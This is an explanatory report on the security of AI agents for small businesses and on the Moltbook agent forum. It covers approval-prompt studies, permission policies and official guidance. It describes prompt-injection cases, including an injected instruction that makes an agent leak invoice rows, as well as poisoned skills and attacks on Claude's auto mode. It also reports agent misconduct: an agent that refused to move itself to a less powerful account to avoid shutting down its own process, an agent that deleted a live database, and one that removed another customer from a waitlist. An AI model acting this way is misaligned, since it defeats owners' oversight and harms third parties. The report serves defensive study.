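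Akhond and colleagues argue that users keep recommending these measures because the software lacks them, and that developers should build them in. The repeated recommendations are weak evidence for this, since people would probably keep recommending good passwords even if every program required one. A better argument is that building the measures in also protects owners who never read the advice on Reddit.

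### Whether non-technical owners can follow it

Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, write that non-technical owners may not understand the warnings, may not know what to do about them, and may lack the skill to do it. The paper names seven risks: excessive access, poisoned add-ons, injected instructions, mistaken actions, leaked credentials, runaway bills and flaws left by hurried development. It proposes a step for each one in plain language.

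Some of the steps are easy. If the shop owner buys credit from the model company in advance and doesn't link a credit card, the service stops when the money runs out, which would limit the cost of an agent stuck in a loop overnight. Other steps need more judgement. Zheng and colleagues recommend installing security updates at once but waiting three to five days for other updates, so the owner has to work out from the release notes which kind she has. They also recommend installing skills only from ClawHub, after a scan, but one Reddit commenter in the York study advised trusting nothing there.

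The researchers also built a skill that checks an agent's settings and guides the owner through repairs. Ten people with no background in computing tried it. All ten completed the check and fixed at least one problem. Six completed all the repairs, and all six were among the seven who understood the repair guides. The other three found the guides confusing. The average security score rose from 67.75 to 83.30 out of 100.

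This is fair evidence that people without training can improve their settings with help. It is weaker evidence that they became safer, because the score came from the tool's own checklist and nobody attacked the agents afterwards. There was also no comparison group. Participants rated their own awareness of the risks slightly lower afterwards, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.8 before, and explained that doing the work had shown them gaps in their knowledge.

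The tool also has limits that more practice wouldn't remove. Part of its protection consists of rules added to the text files the agent reads, and an agent may ignore such rules, as one did in July 2025 when it deleted a live database. In the researchers' trials, the agent refused to move itself to a less powerful user account because the move would have shut down the program it was running on. That change most reduces what a compromised agent can reach, and the owner would have to make it by hand.

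### How often people approve without checking

An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action so that a person can allow or refuse it. Many safety plans rely on this step, including the shop owner's plan to confirm each payment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Experiments that include requests known to be bad give better evidence. Anthropic ran one in 2026, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) each describe another.

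| Study | Who decided | The bad request | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers during coding work | One clearly dangerous command | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt | An action that broke the user's stated limits | 55% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | An action beyond the assigned task | 40% |

The rates differ partly because the participants had different jobs. Hossain's volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with another task and saw only one dangerous command, which is closer to the shop owner's situation. But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than she would be. Some of the actions Yan counted as unwanted are ones many people would welcome, such as calling the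 airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.

Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do, for instance because it named a script without describing its contents.

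People may also be in the wrong frame of mind to check an agent. *Are You Sure?* (2026) contrasts people reading a suspicious email, who ask whether it is safe, with people delegating a task, who mainly want to know whether it is done. The shop owner might examine a stranger's invoice closely but approve the same invoice when her own agent presents it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A program that infers a standing preference from 20 quick approvals could therefore be wrong, because she may just have been tired.

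### Better prompts and rules set in advance

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better permission prompt would help. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains more than the totals.

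Researchers gave four groups of 20 people increasingly informative approval prompts. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the ordinary prompt to 43% when it showed the exact action, 33% when it added the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps, and 24% when it also stated the combined consequence of those steps. The last improvement is uncertain because its statistical range includes zero. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86% across the four groups.

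The typical decision took about 33 seconds with the best prompt and 16 with the ordinary one. An owner with 50 payments a day would spend roughly 28 minutes checking them instead of 14, and she might still approve a quarter of the bad ones. A prompt about a forged invoice would also need to show the right comparison, such as the new account number beside the one she used last month.

She could instead set rules in advance so that the agent interrupts her less. Yan had 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. When the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved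 it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who had to decide every action.

The difference doesn't prove that writing rules makes people careless, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and they saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. A rule that the agent may never pay an account the shop owner hasn't entered herself would protect her more firmly than a rule that it must ask her.

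### What a firm can do

A firm with several employees can defend itself in ways that one person can't. The most detailed official advice for firms is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. Suppose a company's bookkeeper lets an agent use her bank login, and the agent pays the wrong account. The bank's records will show that the bookkeeper made the payment. If the agent has a separate login, investigators can tell which of them made the payment, and the company can revoke the agent's access without locking out the bookkeeper.

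Credentials should also expire when a job is finished, because a thief who steals a permanent key can use it for months. For the most powerful actions, the agencies recommend issuing a key only when the agent needs it. A forged invoice can still fool the agent while its key is valid.

Logs help only if the agent can't alter them. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a dishonest employee asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. They also acknowledge that logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find.

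Employees may install agents without telling anyone. The guidance recommends keeping a register of approved agents, comparing it regularly with the agents running, and refusing access to any that aren't on it. This works when an agent has to request access under its own name, but less well when an employee connects one to her own mailbox, because the agent then uses a login the mail system already accepts. The firm may also have to control which programs staff can install, and offer an approved agent so that they have less reason to hide one.

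The shop owner can copy some of a larger firm's defences. She can run the agent under a separate user account on her laptop and ask her bank whether it offers a second login with a lower limit. She can't copy the separation of duties that a larger firm gets from having one employee prepare a payment and another approve it. Her part-time assistant could approve payments, but only if the assistant knows the suppliers and doesn't just approve whatever the agent has prepared.

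### What software suppliers can do

Developers can choose safe defaults to protect owners who never change a setting. Zheng and colleagues report that OpenClaw changed one default in versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1. Commands now run in a sandbox by default if the software needed for one is installed. This improves on the version in which AgentWorm spread, but owners who haven't installed that software don't get this protection and may not know it.

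In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check on each action. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers stopped 14%. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A human check adds very little if the human is tired and looking at the same command. It may add more when the human has information the program lacks, such as a supplier's real account number.

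Anthropic sells the product and chose which results to publish, but some of the testing was outside its control. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system, waited for Anthropic to strengthen it, and attacked again with examples Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share that got past the check fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. About 42 of 720 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent protection, although OpenAI released a new version of that protection soon after the tests.

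Published results like these help a buyer choose between finished products, but they are less useful to the shop owner because no company tests her particular combination of software. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Marketplaces could take over some of the checking of skills, but scanners often disagree about which ones are malicious. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub by three scanning tools. Of the skills marked as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool, not always the same one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. The tools look for different things. One mainly searches for known malware, and another for risky meaning in the instructions. A marketplace that removed every flagged skill would probably remove many honest ones, while one that waited for all three tools to agree would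 leave nearly all the flagged skills in place.

Limiting what a skill can do may protect owners better than judging its author's intentions. But a shop owner can't add such limits herself if the software gives each skill all of the agent's privileges.

### What governments have offered

The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. It divides the risks of AI agents into five categories:

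- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure setup. A system might check an agent's permissions once, at startup, and keep relying on that check after circumstances have changed.
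- Behaviour risks arise when the agent acts in ways its owner didn't expect. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. This category also includes manipulation by injected instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, which let one error or compromise spread to the others.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which part of a system caused a harmful action, or who should answer for it.

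The five categories overlap, and one forged invoice could involve all of them. The agencies don't rank them. They treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, which supports the view that old precautions still matter, but they also warn that rules designed for human staff don't always work for agents.

The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop owner shouldn't let hers pay invoices or read customer records. But the agencies wrote for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, where a mistake could cut off a city's water. A shop can reasonably accept more risk, though the agencies don't say how much.

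The agencies' guidance refers readers to other bodies for more detailed standards. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has published a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. The US standards agency NIST describes a design called zero trust architecture, in which a system verifies each request, even one from inside the network. Both are more useful to a firm with technical staff than to a shop. The agencies consider the standards for agents immature, and warn that existing frameworks may miss some attacks specific to agents.

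China's national computer emergency response centre has warned users that OpenClaw poses serious security risks, according to Zheng and colleagues. The government has also restricted its use in state agencies and banks, but those restrictions wouldn't protect a private shop.

A case from Australia shows how little this guidance helps people harmed by someone else's agent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a personal assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre responded by reminding owners to use AI carefully. That came too late to help the customer who lost the place, who may never have installed an agent.

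The joint guidance leaves legal responsibility largely to organisations. It tells them to define in their own policies who is accountable for an agent and who owns the risk, and it states that it isn't legal advice. Such a policy can settle which manager answers for a mistake, but if the shop owner's agent pays a forged invoice, her policy can't decide whether she, her bank or a software company should bear the loss, because the bank and the software company never agreed to it.

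### Whether strict defaults would defeat the purpose

Developers who resist stricter defaults argue that people adopt agents to avoid supervising every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes this case against the company's earlier design, which required users to approve every shell command and file change. The company considered that design safe, but users couldn't start a large task and walk away. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

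A strict default may protect fewer people than a milder one, because owners can turn it off. If a setting would stop every harmful action but half of owners disable it, it protects only the other half. The joint guidance instead recommends that organisations put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. That is easier to require in a power company, where managers can lock the settings, than on a laptop whose owner can change them.

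Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The busiest programmers may have been the first to switch, so this figure doesn't establish how much work the permission prompts had been preventing.

Some safeguards inconvenience the owner more than others. A spending limit, expiring keys and a control panel closed to the internet rarely interrupt ordinary work. A sandbox gets in the way when the agent needs a file outside it, but not when it is comparing packaging prices. Approval prompts are the most disruptive, so they make more sense for a few serious actions than for everything. The shop owner loses very little if the agent has to wait until morning to pay a new account, since few invoices are due overnight. The delay would be a bigger problem for a firm whose agent gives refunds to customers overnight.

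Even with good defaults, she would have to decide which accounts to connect, enter her suppliers' bank details and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. When a supplier's account number changes, she would need to ring the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

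## Whether consciousness and collective minds draw attention away from security

Some security researchers complain that the public hears too much about whether AI systems are conscious or could form a collective mind, and too little about practical dangers such as stolen passwords. This complaint combines two claims, that these topics get more attention than security and that they draw attention away from it. The claims need separate evidence, because a story about conscious machines might also lead people to a security warning they would otherwise have missed. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a good test case because it became known within days for both its strange posts and its weak security.

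### Moltbook's first week

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. He built it with his own agent because he wanted the agent to do more than answer his email. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) describes it as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Owners, many of them OpenClaw users, told their agents to join. An agent could then return every few hours to read new posts and write its own.

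*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours. Posts appeared about the agents' own consciousness, a private language and the end of humanity. One announced a "Church of Molt" with 63 places left for prophets, and its religion became known as Crustafarianism.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. "Takeoff" means a rapid rise in AI's abilities. Elon Musk replied that these were the very early stages of the singularity, which Daily Dot describes as the predicted point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Karpathy had shared a post whose author seemed to object to performing for a human audience. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be an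 agent had written the post.

Karpathy soon became much less enthusiastic. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him calling it a "dumpster fire" and advising people not to run such agents on their own computers. He had tried the software only on an isolated system, and even then he was scared.

### The open database and the 17,000 owners

Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors would and within minutes found a database key in its public code. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read or change each record. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, this database had none, so anyone with the key could read and change almost everything. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

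The exposed data included login tokens for 1.5 million agents, which would have let an outsider post as any of them. It also included 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts. Wiz counted 35,000 exposed email addresses, while Reuters' *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (2026) reported more than 6,000. These figures are probably consistent, because Reuters counted only the owners of agents, and Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for another Moltbook product.

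The ability to change posts was more dangerous than the leak. Agents with access to their owners' files and accounts were reading the site, so an intruder could have put instructions in front of thousands of them by editing one popular post. Wiz altered a post to prove it was possible, but did not report that anyone had used the flaw for an attack. Wiz first contacted Schlicht's team on the evening of 31 January, which finished the repairs a little over three hours later.

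The database also listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. A typical owner probably had fewer. Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total included those, the other owners had about 29 agents each. Most of the registered agents seem to have been inactive, since Li found posts or comments from only 55,932 of them in the first two weeks.

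### How much of the content people had prompted

A person can write a post herself and publish it under an agent's name, tell the agent what to say, or give it a personality and let it post unattended. Only the first kind of post is fake. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that its data may contain such fakes, and that one person may control several agents.

Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of Moltbook as "more puppetry than autonomy". *When Agents Talk* (2026) also concludes that the agents were not fully autonomous, because their owners wrote the files that set their beliefs, personalities and posting rules. It describes people who ran spam and prompt-injection campaigns on the site, which a hostile owner can do by writing instructions for them in those files.

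Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person prompts should post irregularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their average, so that perfectly even posting scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li also found that no clearly autonomous agent wrote the first post on any of six subjects that had made Moltbook famous, including consciousness and Crustafarianism.

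These percentages are less certain than they look. Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and had to exclude the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times. Moltbook also shut down for about 44 hours in early February. Unless Li removed that gap before calculating, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the two weeks, except during the shutdown, would score slightly above 1.0 and count as human-influenced. Between 7 and 10 February, after the site reopened, 39.3% of active agents counted as autonomous.

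Li tested the method mainly by looking at which agents returned first after the shutdown, but the paper reports conflicting results. In one passage the agents with irregular timing came back first, and in another the agents on a regular schedule did. The study is reasonable evidence that people prompted many of the posts, but weak evidence of how many.

Finding the earliest post on a subject also doesn't explain the thousands that followed. Moltbook suggested in its instructions that agents start discussions about "AI/agent life". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told the Associated Press that models learn from Reddit posts and science fiction, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment with science-fiction themes. An agent could therefore write about its own consciousness without being conscious and without anyone dictating the post.

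People continued to influence the agents after the publicity faded. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to mid-June, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the agents with the most varied output tended to supply unusual material and change it when the agent became repetitive. These owners may have been more involved than most, but they described steering their agents over months, which is different from impersonating them.

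### The case that talk of sentience hid the dangers

In Nolan (2026), *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, security researchers call the strange posts a distraction from exposed passwords and malware. George Chalhoub of University College London says the conversations were mostly a performance, but that the site demonstrated what security researchers had been warning about. He asks what would happen if agents like these managed a company's systems or payments. Willison picked Moltbook as the project most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings.

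Counts of Moltbook content give this argument some support. Li cites a finding by Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of the content contained injected instructions, about 2,000 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. By Li's count, posts hostile to humanity made up 0.43% of the total before the shutdown, and posts about Crustafarianism 0.51%. Injected instructions were at least five times as common as either, although the hostile posts and the religion made the headlines. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different samples and definitions. Posts about consciousness were more common than any of these, at 10.2%.

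Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype*, object to the excitement over Moltbook, arguing that chatbots trained on conversations will produce text that looks like conversation, and that readers see intelligence in it because they expect to. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares the reaction to an earlier scare about bots inventing a "secret language", and adds that Moltbook may be risky for other reasons.

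The complaint that dramatic ideas about AI distract from other risks predates Moltbook. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence offer vivid stories that are easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

All this shows that many people misunderstood Moltbook, but none of these critics shows that the misunderstanding hid a danger. That would require evidence that people who read about conscious agents took fewer precautions, or that editors dropped security stories to make room.

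### Four explanations, and the evidence for them

Critics and researchers have suggested several reasons why consciousness and collective minds might attract more attention than security faults. Some evidence supports each reason, but the idea that this attention leads people to neglect security is conjecture.

| Explanation | What has evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| People readily see minds in fluent text | Some chatbot users become convinced that their chatbot is conscious | That this makes them less interested in security |
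| Novelty makes news | Rare posts about religion and hostility to humanity drew worldwide coverage | That security stories would have filled the space |
| Security faults are technical and their costs are scattered | Moltbook's fault was a missing database rule, and many losses caused by agents go unrecorded | That readers ignore such faults for this reason |
| Some parties gain from grand claims | A cryptocurrency token rose 1,800% during the excitement over Moltbook, according to Li | That people with something to gain caused the coverage |

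Some of the evidence that people see minds in text comes from Susan Schneider, a philosopher who writes about AI consciousness. She told Nautilus that people in mental-health crises had written to her because they believed their chatbots were alive. One of them came to her office after ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that he contact her. These cases show that the belief can be strong, but not how common it is.

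The explanation that security is too technical to hold people's attention looks weaker. Journalists described Moltbook's fault in plain words: anyone could take control of any agent on the site. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They did not focus on agent security, but an agent emptying someone's bank account would also be a nearby harm.

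Schneider says that whenever experts discuss superintelligence and consciousness, they are "just selling stock" for AI companies. She gives no figures to support this claim, and security companies also have a financial interest in alarming the public about agents. Wiz, for example, sells cloud security, and its report on Moltbook brought it worldwide publicity. But the open database it reported was real, so a financial motive doesn't make a warning false.

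### How quickly the security faults became news

Journalists reported the faults almost as soon as researchers found them. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the open database independently of Wiz, and 404 Media reported it within days of the launch. Wiz published its findings on 2 February, and Reuters and Fortune covered them the same day. Gizmodo said that the agents were not gaining sentience and then described the privacy risks.

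The Associated Press article that Fortune carried on 6 February shows that one story can cover both subjects. Its headline says that agents had started a religion and were plotting to overthrow humans. The article itself explains the exposed database, the ease of impersonating agents and the warnings about OpenClaw. Someone who read only the headline would have missed these security concerns.

Moltbook's fame probably increased attention to its security. Wiz says it examined the site because it had gone viral, and an open database at an unknown start-up would have been less likely to interest Reuters. In this case, talk of AI minds seems to have brought investigators and readers to a security problem. But a less spectacular product with the same flaw might have gone unexamined while attention was on Moltbook, so this case doesn't establish a general rule.

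### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a closely related complaint, that warnings about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm it already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

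In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

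The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Statistically significant after correction |
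|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| Seriousness, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and some will appear to be supported by chance. Only the May rating of seriousness fell, and the larger June experiment did not replicate the drop. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

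The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about agent security, because the headlines concerned extinction, not consciousness, and the immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants could also rate two dangers highly, whereas an editor with one free space on a page or a shop owner with ten spare minutes to read about her agent has to choose between them. Hoes drew a limited conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

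### What counts of news stories can settle

Two studies have counted how often the news covers different risks from AI. One of them, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a language model to sort 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. Privacy and security came second to last, which seems to support the complaint that other topics draw attention away from security. But malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, disinformation and manipulation, appeared in 31% to 39% of articles, depending on the country. A story about criminals hijacking an agent could reasonably go in either category.

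*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Privacy appeared in 13.6% of them and existential risk, the more speculative subject, in 7.2%. However, privacy is a much broader subject than the security of agents. The study gives no figure for risks in the operation of AI systems because the language model could not identify some categories reliably enough, so the missing figure is not evidence that newspapers ignored those risks.

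Neither study counted stories about consciousness separately. Their coverage ends in October 2024, more than a year before Moltbook opened, and leaves out most paywalled articles.

No published count appears to directly compare the attention given to agent security with that given to machine consciousness or collective AI minds in news stories, research papers, funding or survey answers. The claim that security gets less attention is therefore untested. Moltbook would be a practical place to start. Researchers could collect every news story from its first month and record the headline's main subject, how much of the text each subject received and how many people read the story. They would need to record headlines and text separately to avoid misclassifying articles like the one from the Associated Press.

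### The case for studying minds and groups

Schneider agrees with the critics that the agents on Moltbook were not conscious. She is "very skeptical" that any chatbot is, but wants researchers to examine the question with an open mind, because they could otherwise make a mistake or fail the public. She also thinks false beliefs about consciousness do practical harm, because people who become attached to a chatbot may lose their sense of boundaries and give up personal information. On this view, explaining why a chatbot probably isn't conscious helps protect people's data.

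Her main worry about Moltbook is how agents behave as a group. Some years earlier, she and Kyle Kilian had warned in the Wall Street Journal of an "AI mega-system", in which many agents interact across the internet and people lose control of the result. She compares this to an office where every employee is pleasant alone but the team is dysfunctional. She considers Moltbook a toy version because its owner can switch it off, whereas nobody could switch off agents from many companies spread across the internet.

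Schneider also suggests that a network of AI systems could be intelligent as a group, as an ant colony or a corporation is. Muldowney and colleagues doubt such claims. They write that emergence, meaning behaviour that the parts alone do not explain, "may very well be in the eye of the beholder", and that it can depend on how researchers choose to measure it. But Schneider says there is "nothing mystical" about the effects she has in mind. A harmful instruction that spreads from agent to agent is a group effect, whether or not anyone calls the group intelligent.

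The data from Moltbook show little sign of a group mind. In Li's sample, 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. The 1% is probably too low, because Li had only about a ninth of all comments and would often have missed the reciprocal comment. One burst of activity that looked social was mostly automated posting. Four accounts, probably run together, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early sample, almost all of them on one day.

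Research on collective behaviour has still produced results that matter for security. Lai and colleagues found that the typical agent's posts became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like those of other agents. Hammond and colleagues had recommended watching for such convergence. The same methods could help test whether agents also share weaknesses, which similar posts alone don't prove.

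### The public, researchers, firms and governments

The complaint that consciousness and collective minds draw attention away from security is least plausible for governments, since five countries have issued joint guidance on agent security and China has restricted OpenClaw. The joint guidance also treats collective behaviour as part of security.

Researchers don't seem to neglect security either. In their literature review, Truong-Le and colleagues found hundreds of kinds of attack on agents. Several studies of Moltbook deal with manipulation or injected instructions, and none of those studies depends on agents being conscious. Without a similar review of work on consciousness, however, nobody can say which field is larger or better funded.

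Firms have a direct reason to care about security, since an agent's mistake can cost them money, and many companies now sell products to prevent such mistakes. But a firm can know about a risk and still launch a product without basic protection. Nagli said that people who build software by instructing an AI often "just want it to work". He was describing haste. Talk about consciousness did not cause that haste, and reducing such talk would not fix it.

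The complaint is most plausible for the general public, but there is also the least evidence about them. News reports show what people could have read, not what they did read or remember. A survey could ask agent owners whether they had heard of Moltbook's religion, its open database and prompt injection, and then check how they had set up their own agents. If owners who knew only about the religion had taken fewer precautions than those who had heard of none of the three, that would be some evidence of distraction. If they had taken as many or more, that would suggest that talk of conscious agents doesn't harm owners' security.
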